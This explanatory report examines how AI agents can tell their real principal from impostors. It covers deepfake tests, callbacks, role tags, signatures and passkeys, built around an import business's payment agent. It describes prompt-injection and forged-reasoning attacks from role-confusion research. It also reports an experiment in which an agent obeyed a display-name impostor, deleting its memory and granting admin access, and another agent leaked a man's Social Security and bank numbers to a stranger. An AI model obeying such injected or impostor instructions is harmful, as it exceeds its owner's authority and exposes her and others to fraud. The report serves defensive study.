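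Mittal and colleagues found that 43 people told real from fake with 81.2 per cent accuracy in a sample of 150 videos. They also used software to score how badly the fakes failed, from 0 to 100. Covering the face with a hand was the most effective task, with an average score of 91.4, compared with 13.0 with no task.

Newer software has made covering part of the face a weaker test. Firc and colleagues ran 108 live sessions with six people and two face-swap programs, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Against FaceFusion, the detector scored 0.910 when people held still and 0.840 when they covered part of the face. FaceFusion has a setting that leaves a hand out of the area it replaces, which may explain the drop,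 but Firc and colleagues did not test the program with the setting off.

A series of random tasks still helped. Over whole sessions with five to nine tasks, the AUC was 0.988, compared with 0.878 for holding still at the start. The complete system missed two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. Fakes also typically took about a second longer to complete a task, although a slow connection could presumably cause the same delay. The test included only six people, so these figures could be quite different elsewhere.

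For phone calls, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024), in *PITCH*, had 100 people read sentences while doing tasks such as whispering, cupping a hand over the mouth or talking over music. They tested 20 tasks and used voice converters to turn 18,600 recordings into 1.6 million fakes. Software then gave each recording a degradation score:

M = ⅓ × [(1 − C) + W + (1 − R/5)]

C is 1 if the software detects that the caller did the task and 0 if it doesn't. W is the share of word information lost, and R is a rating for naturalness out of 5. Suppose a voice converter turns a whisper into ordinary speech, loses 40 per cent of the word information and gets a rating of 3. Its score is (1 + 0.4 + 0.4) ÷ 3 = 0.6, above the study's threshold of 0.25 for counting a recording as fake. A genuine whisper that loses 10 per cent and gets a rating of 3.5 scores about 0.13.

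On ordinary speech, the score barely separated fakes from genuine recordings, with an AUC of 0.56. The ten best tasks raised the average AUC to 0.887. Tasks also helped human listeners, who were right 52.2 per cent of the time about ordinary speech and 90.2 per cent of the time when the caller talked over a song. Their average accuracy across the tests was 72.6 per cent. It rose to 79.4 per cent when they saw the software's verdict before giving a final answer, and to 84.5 per cent when its verdict could override theirs. The software alone was right 87.7 per cent of the time.

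Voice tasks, like video ones, become less effective as the faking software improves. An earlier system, *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023), used nine tasks, and Mittal and colleagues found that a newer voice converter made six of them ineffective. They did not test their own tasks against commercial services such as ElevenLabs. They argue that some task will always defeat voice converters because the converters don't simulate the physics of human speech. Even if they are right, a person checking a caller needs to know which task still works.

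Passing a deepfake test shows only that software probably isn't altering the caller's voice or face. A fraudster who speaks in his own voice passes easily, so the listener must still recognise the caller. To do this, an AI agent would need a trustworthy sample of its owner's voice or face to compare with the caller's.

### Calling back on a known number

A simpler check is to hang up and call the person back on a number known before the request arrived. Even an impostor who imitates the voice perfectly won't receive that call unless they also control the number. The number displayed on an incoming call is much weaker evidence, because callers can falsify it.

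Motor1 reports that in the Ferrari case, the WhatsApp messages did not come from Vigna's usual number, and the impostor tried to explain this on the phone. A call to the usual number would probably have exposed him without a question about books. People who have no trusted number can look one up themselves. Taste of Country, a music site that passed on the FBI's warning, includes this step in its instructions.

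Calling back also works against the fraudster who tells the import business that its supplier has a new bank account. The owner or her agent should call the supplier on the number in an old contract, since a forged invoice can carry a forged phone number. An attacker might prepare for this by first sending a friendly message about the supplier's new phone number, so the agent should call the old number to confirm before changing the stored one.

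Calling a person back to verify her identity fails if an attacker has taken over her number. In a SIM swap, he persuades the phone company to move her number to his own SIM card, so her calls reach him. He can also redirect her calls by setting up call forwarding. If he has broken into her messaging account, a call back through that app may reach him too, and he can answer in a clone of her voice. A code word can still stop him, unless she once sent it through that account.

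## How does a language model tell who is giving it instructions?

A language model receives everything as one stream of text. For the import business's agent, the stream includes standing instructions from the company that built the app, the owner's messages, the emails and invoices the agent has opened, and the model's own earlier replies. Even when the owner gives the right code word or answers a callback, the model learns of it through text. The model has to work out which parts of the stream are instructions from someone it should obey and which are only material to read.

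Software usually labels the text in a language model's input with role tags, which show whether it comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces these tags to a formatting trick. Early language models continued whatever text they received, so a model given "What is 1+1?" might respond with "What is 2+2?" People got answers by typing a label for each speaker, which made the text look like a conversation. Developers later replaced the typed labels with tags that software inserts and users can't control. They added more tags as models gained new abilities, including one for the model's private reasoning and one for tool output, such as web pages.

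The tags also affect how much authority a piece of text has, because developers train models to follow instructions tagged as the user's and to treat tool output as information. If the training works, the owner can have her agent pay an invoice, but a sentence hidden in the invoice can't redirect the payment.

### The order of authority

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source. An instruction with more authority overrides one with less. The levels run from highest to lowest:

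| Level | Where the instructions come from | Example for the import business |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec itself | Don't help anyone break the law |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or messages it adds | Apply extra safeguards if the user is a child |
| Developer | The company that built the app | Get a second approval for payments above €1,000 |
| User | The person using the app | Pay the supplier today |
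| Guideline | Defaults that context can override | Don't swear |
| No authority | Tool output, quoted text and the model's earlier replies | "Use our new bank account", in an invoice |

The Spec calls the app builder a developer, although OpenAI is the company that trained the model.

The model should decide what to do by collecting the instructions in the system, developer and user messages, then dropping any that conflict with a higher-level instruction. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one wins. An impostor who can send a message as the user can therefore override the real user's earlier instructions without having higher authority. If she said on Monday never to pay a new account without asking her, a message on Tuesday that appears to come from her can cancel that rule. A limit set by the developer would still apply, because the user can't override it.

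Tool output has no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives it some. This rule protects the business from instructions in the invoice, but it also denies authority to emails the owner really wrote if the agent reads them through an email tool. She can tell the agent to follow the instructions she sends by email, but the agent then has to decide which emails are hers, and the tag shows only that they came from the email tool.

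OpenAI published a new version of the Spec on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it with the old one and finds the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. The new version lists manipulation by third parties as a separate source of risk. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that it also explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. Using context this way should help an agent notice when a request is out of character for its owner, but an impostor who has read the owner's mailbox can also supply convincing context.

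### What a role tag doesn't show

A role tag identifies a place in the conversation where several people or programs may be able to put text. The app sets the tag and the model can't check it, so the tag is only as reliable as the app's software. The 2025 Spec describes the user role as a catch-all for data the model should receive, so a message tagged as the user's may contain text that no user typed.

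Many businesses connect their own software to a model through its programming interface, or API. The 2025 Spec states that the assistant then has "no way of knowing" whether there is an end user separate from the app builder. If there is, the model can't determine how its messages relate to what that person sees. Suppose the agent asks, "Did you approve this payment?" and the reply is "Yes". The app may have shown the question to the owner, or a program may have answered it without her. In both cases, the model receives the same word under the same tag.

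App builders can also send the model "assistant" messages that it never wrote, for example to show it what a good reply looks like. Someone who has taken over the app could insert a reply in which the agent confirms that the owner gave the right code word. The Spec gives the assistant's earlier messages no authority, so the model shouldn't obey this one as an order. But the model might still believe it, because it may have no other record of the conversation to check it against. A separate program could record each identity check, which would help as long as the attacker doesn't control everything the model receives.

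OpenAI may add system messages that app builders don't know about, and the user may not know about either party's instructions. If the agent refuses a payment, its owner may not be able to tell whose rule it is following.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction. The model rarely has information about the safeguards outside it. The import business's agent, for example, may not know whether the bank compares the name on a payment with the name on the account. The agent would be unwise to approve a doubtful payment on the assumption that the bank will catch a mistake.

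### When style outweighs the tag

These problems would exist even if models always read role tags correctly, and they often don't. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions where a model should find only information, such as on a web page or in an email. The attack succeeds if the model follows them.

Earlier studies had found that moving an instruction from one role to another often did not change a model's output. This could mean that the model misidentified where the text came from, or that it identified the source correctly and followed the instruction anyway. To find out which, Ye and colleagues measured what happens inside the model as it processes text.

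A model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses those numbers to estimate each token's role. If they had trained it on ordinary conversations, the probe could have learned to recognise the style of the text instead of the tag, because text with a user tag also tends to sound like a user.

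They avoided this by taking passages of web text that were not conversations and putting each passage inside five different tags: system, user, reasoning, reply to the user, and tool output. The words were identical each time, so the probe could learn only from the changes that the tags caused. They used 1,250 text sequences for each model. For a token t that the model represents by the numbers hₜ, they defined

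Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

This is the probability, according to the probe, that the token has the user role. They defined similar measures for the other roles.

The researchers first tried the probe on a short conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85 per cent probability of being reasoning. The average was 83 per cent without tags and 85 per cent when the whole conversation was inside user tags. Even inside user tags, the reasoning had a Userness of only 2 per cent. The tags had almost no effect on how the model represented text that sounded like reasoning.

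User text gave a similar result across four models and 200 real conversations. When the researchers put it inside tool tags, its Userness was still 76 to 88 per cent, and the probability that it was tool output never exceeded 20 per cent. An email that sounds like a user's request could therefore register mostly as user text, even though the software has correctly tagged it as tool output. The attacker might not need to imitate the owner, because the probe measures resemblance to users in general.

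### Confusion and hijacked agents

To test whether this confusion makes attacks more likely to succeed, Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarise web pages that each contained a hidden command to send a private file to an outsider. The command was always the same, but the researchers varied the text around it, using 212 templates. They measured the Userness of the command in 1,000 attempts and recorded whether the agent sent the file. The attack succeeded in 2 per cent of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and 70 per cent in the group with the highest.

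Templates that falsely said the command came from the user made up 24 per cent of all templates, but accounted for all of the top 5 per cent by Userness. Just claiming to be the user could make the model represent the command more like a user's. The claim didn't explain the whole result, though, because even among the templates that made it, attempts with higher Userness succeeded more often.

The measure predicted whether hijacking would succeed before the model had written any of its response. This is good evidence that role confusion and hijacking occur together, but it doesn't fully establish that the confusion causes the hijacking, because changing the text around a command might also make the command more persuasive in some other way.

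Another experiment makes a causal link more likely. The researchers wrote text that imitated a model's private reasoning and gave reasons for complying with a harmful request, then put it in messages tagged as the user's. When they rephrased the text to keep the argument but remove the imitated style, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. Absurd reasons worked almost as well as plausible ones, succeeding 60 per cent of the time compared with 63 per cent. The models seem to have treated the forged text as conclusions they had already reached, so the quality of the argument hardly mattered. Rephrasing can change more than a text's apparent source, but the success of the absurd reasons is hard to explain if the models were judging them as someone else's claims.

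The models also represented a token less strongly as part of the system prompt the further it was from the start of the input, and inserting more system tags did not change this. This may be why models give less priority to system instructions in long prompts. If the import business's agent has several pages of standing instructions, a payment limit on the last page may have less effect than one at the top.

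Ye and colleagues used their probes on only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Larger models may separate roles better.

### The agent that accepted a false owner

An agent can also read every tag correctly and still obey the wrong person. This happened in an experiment that Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) report in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging services, a lasting memory and tools. The agents had email accounts, could run commands on their own virtual machines, and talked to people on Discord, a chat platform. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

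One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris. Someone other than Chris repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash treated the requests as suspicious, refused to cooperate further and said such requests should go to Chris.

The impostor then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Anyone can change a display name, but each Discord account also has a user ID that stays the same. Ash noticed that the user ID didn't match and refused again.

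The impostor then opened a new private channel with Ash under the same false name. In that channel, Ash could not see the earlier conversation or its own suspicions. It judged from the display name and the tone of the messages that it was talking to Chris, and it made no further checks. When the impostor asked it to shut down, it began preparing to do so.

The impostor then told Ash to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of its dealings with people, and Ash complied. The impostor also changed Ash's name and gave someone else administrative access. By the end, Chris had lost control of the agent.

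Ash made the right check in the first channel, but nothing required it to repeat the check in the second. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent can compare it with the sender's ID in every channel. This would have helped on Discord, but an agent that also uses email and other services would need a reliable identifier for the owner on each one, or the owner would have to sign requests with a key.

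A separate incident shows how much influence an owner's message can have. A researcher whom Ash had named in a public post without permission spent a long time pressing it to make amends, and Ash eventually agreed to leave the server and stopped responding to other users. Then Chris, its owner, told Ash that the server was Ash's and that it should remove anyone who wanted it gone. Ash immediately agreed to stay. Owners need to be able to overrule their agents this way, but an impostor who passed as the owner could use the same power to undo any promise or precaution with one message.

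### A stranger who claimed to work with the owner

An impostor may not need to pose as the owner. Shapira and colleagues created another agent, Jarvis, to manage the mailbox of a fictional man called Danny. The emails they put in the mailbox contained his Social Security number, bank account number and medical details.

A researcher whom Jarvis didn't know introduced himself, mentioned Danny and asked for help with an invented project. He claimed his whole team would email Jarvis about it. He cited a deadline and asked for a list of the emails that had arrived within a 12-hour period, and Jarvis listed six. He then asked for their full text, and Jarvis sent it, including Danny's Social Security and bank account numbers. When he asked Jarvis to check that the list was complete, it returned 18 email conversations.

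Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number, so it had some protection against obviously sensitive questions. But it disclosed the number when the researcher asked for the email that contained it. Only the researcher's own story connected him to Danny. If the import business's agent behaved the same way, a caller who knew the owner's name and claimed to be her new accountant might get the supplier's invoices, including the details needed to forge the next one.

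Some agents obeyed people who didn't claim any authority. The agents Mira and Doug ran commands, moved files and did other tasks for someone who was not their owner, even when the requests had no clear purpose. Ash gave another outsider a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine. This was a failure of authorisation, because the agents let people do things that only the owner should have been able to do. They did not necessarily mistake anyone for the owner.

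The agents didn't obey everyone. The agent Doug refused to arrange a meeting between its owner and an outsider because the request seemed suspicious, although it revealed the owner's private email address in the process. In other cases, agents recognised attempts to manipulate them and refused.

The study shows that an agent can make the right identity check in one conversation and omit it in the next, but it was exploratory, and Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often such failures happen. The participants were looking for weaknesses, and one successful attack was enough to show that a weakness existed. The software was early and buggy, and the agents had few restrictions on their tools. Ash and Jarvis ran on Kimi K2.5, while Mira and Doug ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so the study doesn't show whether the false Chris would have fooled an agent with a different model.

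### Will better training fix this?

Some evidence supports the view that these are early failures that developers will train away. When Ye and colleagues hid an ordinary malicious command in a web page, it succeeded in at most 2 per cent of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26 per cent. OpenAI also reports that its models have followed the Model Spec more closely over time.

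A model that has only memorised typical attacks may fail when it meets a new one, whereas a model that can recognise the source of a command can ignore it however an attacker phrases it. Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences depend mostly on memorisation. When they added forged reasoning to the same malicious command, its success rate rose to between 56 and 70 per cent. They also cite 2025 research in which human testers almost always broke through the defences of models with nearly perfect scores on standard safety tests.

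The newer models did better in the tests, although not well. On 313 harmful requests in ordinary chat, forged reasoning succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time with OpenAI's o4-mini and between 17 and 52 per cent of the time with its GPT-5 models. Without it, the requests succeeded no more than 4 per cent of the time. The improvement could come from better recognition of roles, but the GPT-5 models also have other safety measures that could explain it. These models are no longer the latest, so current ones may resist this attack better.

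Even a low success rate may not be enough if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose each malicious email has a 2 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 emails works is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

An attacker who sends 100 emails to the import business would then have an 87 per cent chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. In practice, a model that rejects one email will probably reject a similar one. But the attacker can vary the emails, and sending another costs almost nothing.

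Training a model to separate sources can also go wrong. Ye and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which models learned to use a text's position as a shortcut for identifying its role. Such a model can seem to distinguish roles until text appears in an unexpected place. OpenAI says its models don't always follow the Spec for a similar reason, since a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. It also notes that no training process can cover every situation in real use.

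Making models more suspicious also has a drawback, because an agent trained to treat every request to upload a file as suspicious will treat its owner's requests the same way. Ye and colleagues argue that this shifts control from the person to the model's judgment of what is allowed. Asking the owner to confirm seems acceptable for large payments, where a careful bookkeeper would do the same. It is harder to justify for an agent that handles hundreds of small tasks a day, because an agent that needs confirmation for each one may save its owner little work.

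Researchers are working on defences that mark the source of text more strongly. Some repeat the mark throughout the text, whereas ordinary tags appear only at its beginning and end. Others build the source into the numbers that represent each token. Ye and colleagues did not test these methods, but they propose using their probes to check whether such training changes how a model represents roles. They also suggest that a probe could raise an alarm before the model responds if the model represents text tagged as tool output as though it came from a user.

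If one of these methods worked perfectly, the import business's agent would never mistake a line in an invoice for a message from its user. It would still have accepted the false Chris, because his messages did come through the chat, from a user with that name. Training could teach an agent to check the user ID in every new channel, or to refuse to delete its files without stronger proof of identity. But the agent can make these checks only if the software around it supplies an identifier that an impostor can't choose.

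## How can a principal prove who they are to an agent with keys?

A private key lets the agent's software identify its principal by something an impostor can't choose. The owner of the import business can keep a private key on her phone, while the software around her agent keeps the matching public key. When a message in her name asks for something risky, the software requests a signature from the phone. Someone who has broken into her email can read everything she wrote to the agent but can't produce that signature. How much the signature protects her depends on exactly what she signs.

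### One payment, message by message

An email in the owner's name tells the agent to pay a supplier €4,800 into a new bank account. A careful exchange would go like this:

1. The model asks its payment tool to make the payment. The tool belongs to an ordinary program that sits between the model and the bank, and the program puts the payment on hold.
2. The program picks a random nonce and sends it to the owner's phone with an expiry time five minutes away and the exact action: the amount, the payee and the account number. It keeps a copy of all this.
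3. The phone shows the owner the payment. If she agrees, she unlocks her private key with a fingerprint.
4. The phone adds the recipient, meaning the address of the program it is connected to. It then calculates a hash of everything and signs the hash:

   s = Sign(private key, H(recipient, action, nonce, expiry))

H is the hash function and s is the signature, which the phone sends back. The program calculates the same hash from its own address and its stored copy of the request, then checks s with the owner's public key. It also checks that the request hasn't expired and that the nonce is unused. If every check passes, the program marks the nonce as used, makes the payment described in its stored copy, and only then tells the model that the payment has gone out.

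The program pays from its stored copy because a hijacked model could otherwise submit one account for the owner's approval and then switch to another. If she never sent the email, she learns of the request in step 3 and refuses it.

### What fails if she signs less

Without the nonce, a dishonest supplier who got hold of the signed approval could send it again and collect €4,800 twice. An expiry time limits this but doesn't prevent it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a program that checks signed messages to agents and by default accepts them for 300 seconds. A thief could repeat a payment many times in that period, so the program also records every nonce and rejects any message that reuses one.

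If the signed message doesn't include the action, the owner signs only a random number, or nonce. An attacker could ask the real agent to pay him, receive the nonce, and show it to her in a copycat app under the words "Confirm your login". Her signature would be valid for the payment. If the message includes the action, the attacker has to show her the real payment, because a signature on any other text fails the check in step 5.

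Including the recipient in the signed message matters most when the action is the same everywhere, such as "log in". The copycat app can pass on the real agent's login request word for word, and the owner would see nothing odd. If her phone adds the address it is really connected to, the signed message contains the copycat's address and the real agent's program rejects it. A nonce alone would not stop this relay attack.

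The address has to come from software that has access to the connection. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) applies this rule to agents that log in to other services. The software that runs the agent reads the address from the live connection, so an attacker who controls the model's output still can't choose which service a signature is for.

### Why an ordinary program should do the checking

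A model may accept a forged email that includes the line "signature verified", because it processes a signature as more text. A program can avoid this problem by calculating whether the signature is valid, since the result doesn't depend on what the email claims.

Models differ a lot in how well they resist impostors on their own. Kodathala tested 15 models against eight attacks adapted from the experiment in which an agent obeyed a false owner. Each model faced each attack five times, and a single attempt at the dangerous action counted as a failure. The 14 models that completed all eight attacks refused between 38 and 100 per cent of them. Claude Fable 5 refused every attack, while Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model per case, refused half.

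The checking program blocked every dangerous action and took at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision. Kodathala acknowledges that the blocking is no surprise, because the program's rules barred anyone but the owner from using those tools. But it means the owner's safety no longer depends on which model she uses.

This works only if the model can't bypass the program. In tests with two agent systems, Kodathala left their built-in tools switched on, and the model used them to take the sensitive action without contacting the program. The import business should therefore keep its bank login in the checking program and off the agent's machine.

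The model still needs the outcome to continue its work. Bu recommends giving an application the checker's limited result instead of the raw evidence. For the payment, that result could be "The owner's key approved €4,800 to the account ending 7731 at 14:02. This covers no other payment." Telling the model "user verified" would be riskier, because it might treat the next request as approved too.

Bu also distinguishes a failed check from one that never happened. If the owner's phone was off, the model should be told that her approval is missing, so it can remind her. If it receives only "not verified", it may tell her that someone forged her signature.

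An attacker can still plant a false approval in an email, and the model may treat it as real. But the program won't send any money, because it relies on its own record of what the owner signed.

### Signing messages or signing actions

Kodathala's program checks a signature on each message from the user, but not on each action that follows. This is convenient because the owner's app can sign everything she types without asking her. The signature check would also have stopped the impostor who had Chris's display name but no key.

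Kodathala tested how much the signatures add by comparing two versions of the program on nine reconstructed cases from the same experiment. The first version, which only had rules about which files, web addresses and recipients an agent may use, blocked four of them. The second added signed messages to those rules and blocked all nine. The five cases that the rules alone missed involved tools that the real owner needs, so a rule that doesn't depend on who is asking has to allow them for everyone or for no one.

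A signed message doesn't help against the poisoned invoice, though. If the owner signs "Pay today's invoices" and one of them contains hidden text that changes the account number, the order is really hers, but the money goes to a thief. Kodathala found the same limit in a simulated bank. The models attempted seven actions that the attacker wanted, and the program blocked all seven using a list of known payees, with no help from the signatures. The list also blocked one legitimate payment, to a payee the user had never paid before.

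Signing the action would catch this, because the owner's phone would show the changed account number. The two methods also work well together. The program could pay known accounts with only a signed message and ask her to approve payments to new accounts on her phone, which would have let that legitimate payment through.

Kodathala's signatures also differ from the one in the worked example in that both sides hold the same key, so they have the usual weaknesses of a shared secret.

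### Account IDs, codes and passkeys

Many agents use something simpler than a signature on every message or action. The table compares the main methods:

| Method | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed account ID | A stranger who copies the owner's name | Someone who takes over her account |
| Pairing code | Messages from unknown senders | A stranger whom she approves by mistake |
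| One-time code | Reuse of an old password or code | A fake site that passes the code on at once |
| Passkey | Fake sites, even convincing ones | Someone who steals the session after she logs in |
| Approval on a second device | Risky actions she didn't ask for | Actions she approves out of habit or because someone deceived her |

OpenClaw, the software behind the false-owner experiment, failed to check account IDs properly on three chat services. GitHub's *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames* (2026) warned in February that OpenClaw's list of approved senders could match senders by their Telegram usernames, which people can change and others can later reuse. NVD's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes the same mistake with Discord display names in OpenClaw versions before 2026.5.7.

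On Slack, any workspace member could rename themselves to match an approved person. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53823*, the access they gained included the power to approve commands, so an impostor could have approved actions that were supposed to wait for the owner.

OpenClaw can use pairing codes to screen unknown senders. The sender receives an eight-character code, and the agent doesn't process the message until the owner approves that code. The code expires after an hour, and by default each channel holds at most three waiting requests. The codes use capital letters and digits but leave out 0, O, 1 and I, which people confuse, so there are 32⁸, or about a trillion, possibilities.

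An attacker is therefore unlikely to guess the code, but the code doesn't show who the sender is. If someone calling himself the new accountant asks for access, the owner should have the real accountant read the code to her over the phone. She should be especially careful with the first approval, because if OpenClaw has no owner on record yet, that sender becomes the owner and can give privileged commands. Later approvals only give permission to chat.

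A one-time code from an app or text message goes to the account owner. People using agents will be tempted to type it into the chat, where it is as exposed as a code word. The code also doesn't identify which action the owner meant to approve.

Passkeys let a user log in without typing a secret into the site. Under W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the web standard behind passkeys, the user's device creates a separate key pair for each site. To log her in, the site sends a random challenge, and the device signs it after she consents, for example by fingerprint. The browser and the device ensure that only the site that registered the key can use it, so she can't give her passkey to a fake site even if it fools her.

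Google researchers reported in 2019 that codes sent by text message had blocked 96 per cent of bulk phishing attacks on Google users and 76 per cent of attacks aimed at a particular person. A prompt on the user's phone blocked 99 and 90 per cent respectively. No one who used only security keys, small devices that work much like passkeys, fell victim to targeted phishing during the study. People who buy security keys are probably more careful than most, but the keys' design would also lead one to expect this result.

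An ordinary passkey login shows that the owner was there and agreed to log in, but not that she wants to pay anyone. Ganesan's design uses a hash of the action as the challenge, so existing passkeys can sign a particular payment without any change to the devices. The owner decides in advance which actions the agent may take alone and which need her approval. When an action needs her approval, her phone shows her a summary and signs only that action.

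A second device is worth requiring because an agent that controls the owner's laptop might be able to click "Approve" there but can't press her finger to her phone. Ganesan has not yet built a full version, so nobody has measured how well the design works or how much it annoys people.

### When a genuine approval is wrong

After a successful login, a website usually gives the browser a cookie, a small file that keeps the user logged in. A thief who copies the cookie could read what the owner can read and send the agent messages in her name without the passkey. He couldn't approve a payment if each payment needs its own signature.

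A stolen phone is less useful to a thief if its key needs a fingerprint or PIN. But a thief who watched the owner enter the PIN can sign anything, so the owner needs a quick way to cancel the key. NIST requires services to suspend a lost key promptly and lets people report the loss with a single backup password or device. Cancelling a key should be much easier than adding one, because wrongly cancelling a key usually does less damage than leaving a stolen one active.

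Someone might also copy a key without the owner noticing. Passkey signatures can include a counter that should keep rising, and if a copy is in use, it will eventually fail to rise. Ganesan would cancel an agent's key whenever this happens. Bu treats it as a warning sign, since cancelling the key could lock out an honest user whose messages arrived out of order.

Including the recipient in the signed message stops a copycat app, but an attacker can also send his request to the real agent, which then asks the owner to approve it. Suppose the owner approves eight supplier payments every Friday afternoon, and the attacker times his request to arrive among them. It reaches her screen from the right program with a fresh nonce. Only the payee and account number are wrong, and she may be tapping "Approve" without reading them.

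Ganesan admits this danger and says user studies are needed to show whether people read such requests carefully. Until those studies exist, it is safest to assume that people often don't. The program should ask rarely and make unusual requests stand out. A warning such as "You have never paid this account; the last four payments to this supplier went elsewhere" would be harder to miss than an account number alone.

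None of this helps when a forged letter has convinced the owner that the supplier has changed banks. The account number on her screen will match the one in the letter, and her signature will be strong evidence that she approved the wrong account herself. She still needs to call the supplier before she approves the payment.

### Losing the key

An attacker who can't forge the owner's signature can claim to be the owner and say she has lost her phone. If the agent's software then accepts her birthplace and the name of her first pet as proof of identity, an attacker who knows both can impersonate her without the key.

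NIST lists several better ways to recover an account:

- a recovery code that the user saved in advance
- a code sent to an address she registered earlier
- a code sent to someone she trusts
- a repeat of the original identity check

A saved code must contain at least 64 random bits, which gives about 18 billion billion possibilities. The service must also notify the user after every recovery, so she finds out if someone else did it. She should get this notice somewhere the agent can't delete it, since an attacker who controls the agent may also control her mailbox.

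NIST also lets services that have done a risk analysis add their own method, such as a conversation with a staff member. Security questions can easily return this way, because a helpful employee with no other evidence will ask about something personal. NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers* explains that the agency withdrew such questions because the answers are often "private but not secret". Services also often had to store the answers unhashed to accept "Central High" from someone who had registered "Central High School".

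The agent would handle helpdesk requests even less reliably than the employee, so it should not be able to register a new key, however convincing the caller's story.

The simplest protection against losing a key is to set up two from the start, perhaps one on the phone and one on a security key in a drawer. NIST tells services to encourage this. Some passkeys also sync between a person's devices, so a new phone can receive the old key, but an attacker who takes over the syncing account may get it too. Ganesan recommends approving an agent's actions with keys that stay on one device. A spare is more important for these keys because they can't be synced to a replacement.

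Adding a new phone creates another opportunity for fraud. If the user links it with a code, NIST requires that the code work only once, expire within ten minutes, and not be sent by email. A fraudster may still persuade the user to enter a code that links the fraudster's phone instead.

### What an identity document adds

Some providers now check who their customers are. In 2026, Anthropic was introducing identity checks for certain uses of Claude. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says people must show a physical document, such as a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie. Scans, screenshots and digital IDs are not accepted. Someone who verifies an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Another company, Persona, collects and keeps the documents. Anthropic says it does not use them to train its models.

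These checks help the provider keep out people it has banned and comply with the law, but they do little for the import business's agent. Anthropic describes no step that passes the result to Claude, so the model presumably receives the same text from a verified customer as from anyone else.

Even if the provider told the model that the account holder had shown a passport, this would show only who passed the check that day. The person typing now could be a thief using her session cookie. The passport also doesn't show that she owns the business or may approve a €4,800 payment. But if she loses all her keys, the provider could use its record of the check to confirm her identity by comparing it with her and her passport.

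### How far to trust signatures in December 2026

A signature is secure only while the mathematical problem behind it is too hard for a forger to solve. Most signatures in use, including the three types in W3C's sample passkey code, rely on RSA or elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could break both, though nobody has built one yet. NIST has therefore published replacements, including the signature standard ML-DSA, which relies on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

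On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on this kind of lattice problem, found by an internal version of Claude. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers who saw the work in advance, concluded that the attack does not break ML-DSA. The attack gains its advantage as one measure of the lattice's size grows, but ML-DSA keeps that measure fixed at 256 and relies on other changes to increase security.

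The new attack is far slower against ML-DSA than older attacks are. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even at the lowest security level. The panel expects the attack to improve, but nobody knows whether it will ever become practical. CIRG advises using the highest security level a system can support, combining methods based on different mathematics, and making each method easy to replace.

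The news about older methods is harder to judge because the details are secret. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported on 2 December that three US agencies had warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. A day later, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was real and separate from Anthropic's (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms, but said he didn't expect criminals to be able to use the discovery.

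NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its new standards and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move to them, starting with their most critical systems. A US order from June sets a 2031 deadline for moving signatures on the most important systems. For systems that can't change yet, the National Security Agency suggests larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. 1,024-bit RSA keys, which NIST phased out years ago, should be replaced first.

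For the import business, a modern passkey is still far stronger than anything else in this comparison. An approval that expires in five minutes only has to resist forgery for that long, so nobody can use a quantum computer built in 2035 to move money in 2026. Signed records kept for years are more exposed, because they stop proving who approved what once someone can forge the old signatures. The business could protect those records by re-signing them with a newer method before then.

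## Can an AI confirm a message when someone else controls everything it sees?

When an ordinary program checks the owner's signature, the result still reaches the model as text. An attacker who takes over that program can write "The owner's key approved this" without any signature. If the attacker also controls the model's instructions and its record of earlier messages, the model has nothing independent to check the claim against.

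Suppose a thief takes over the server that runs the import business's agent. Posing as the model's developer, he tells the agent that a fraud investigation requires it to send the supplier files to an outside address. The agent uses a tool to check the developer's signature, but the thief has replaced the tool with one that returns a valid result.

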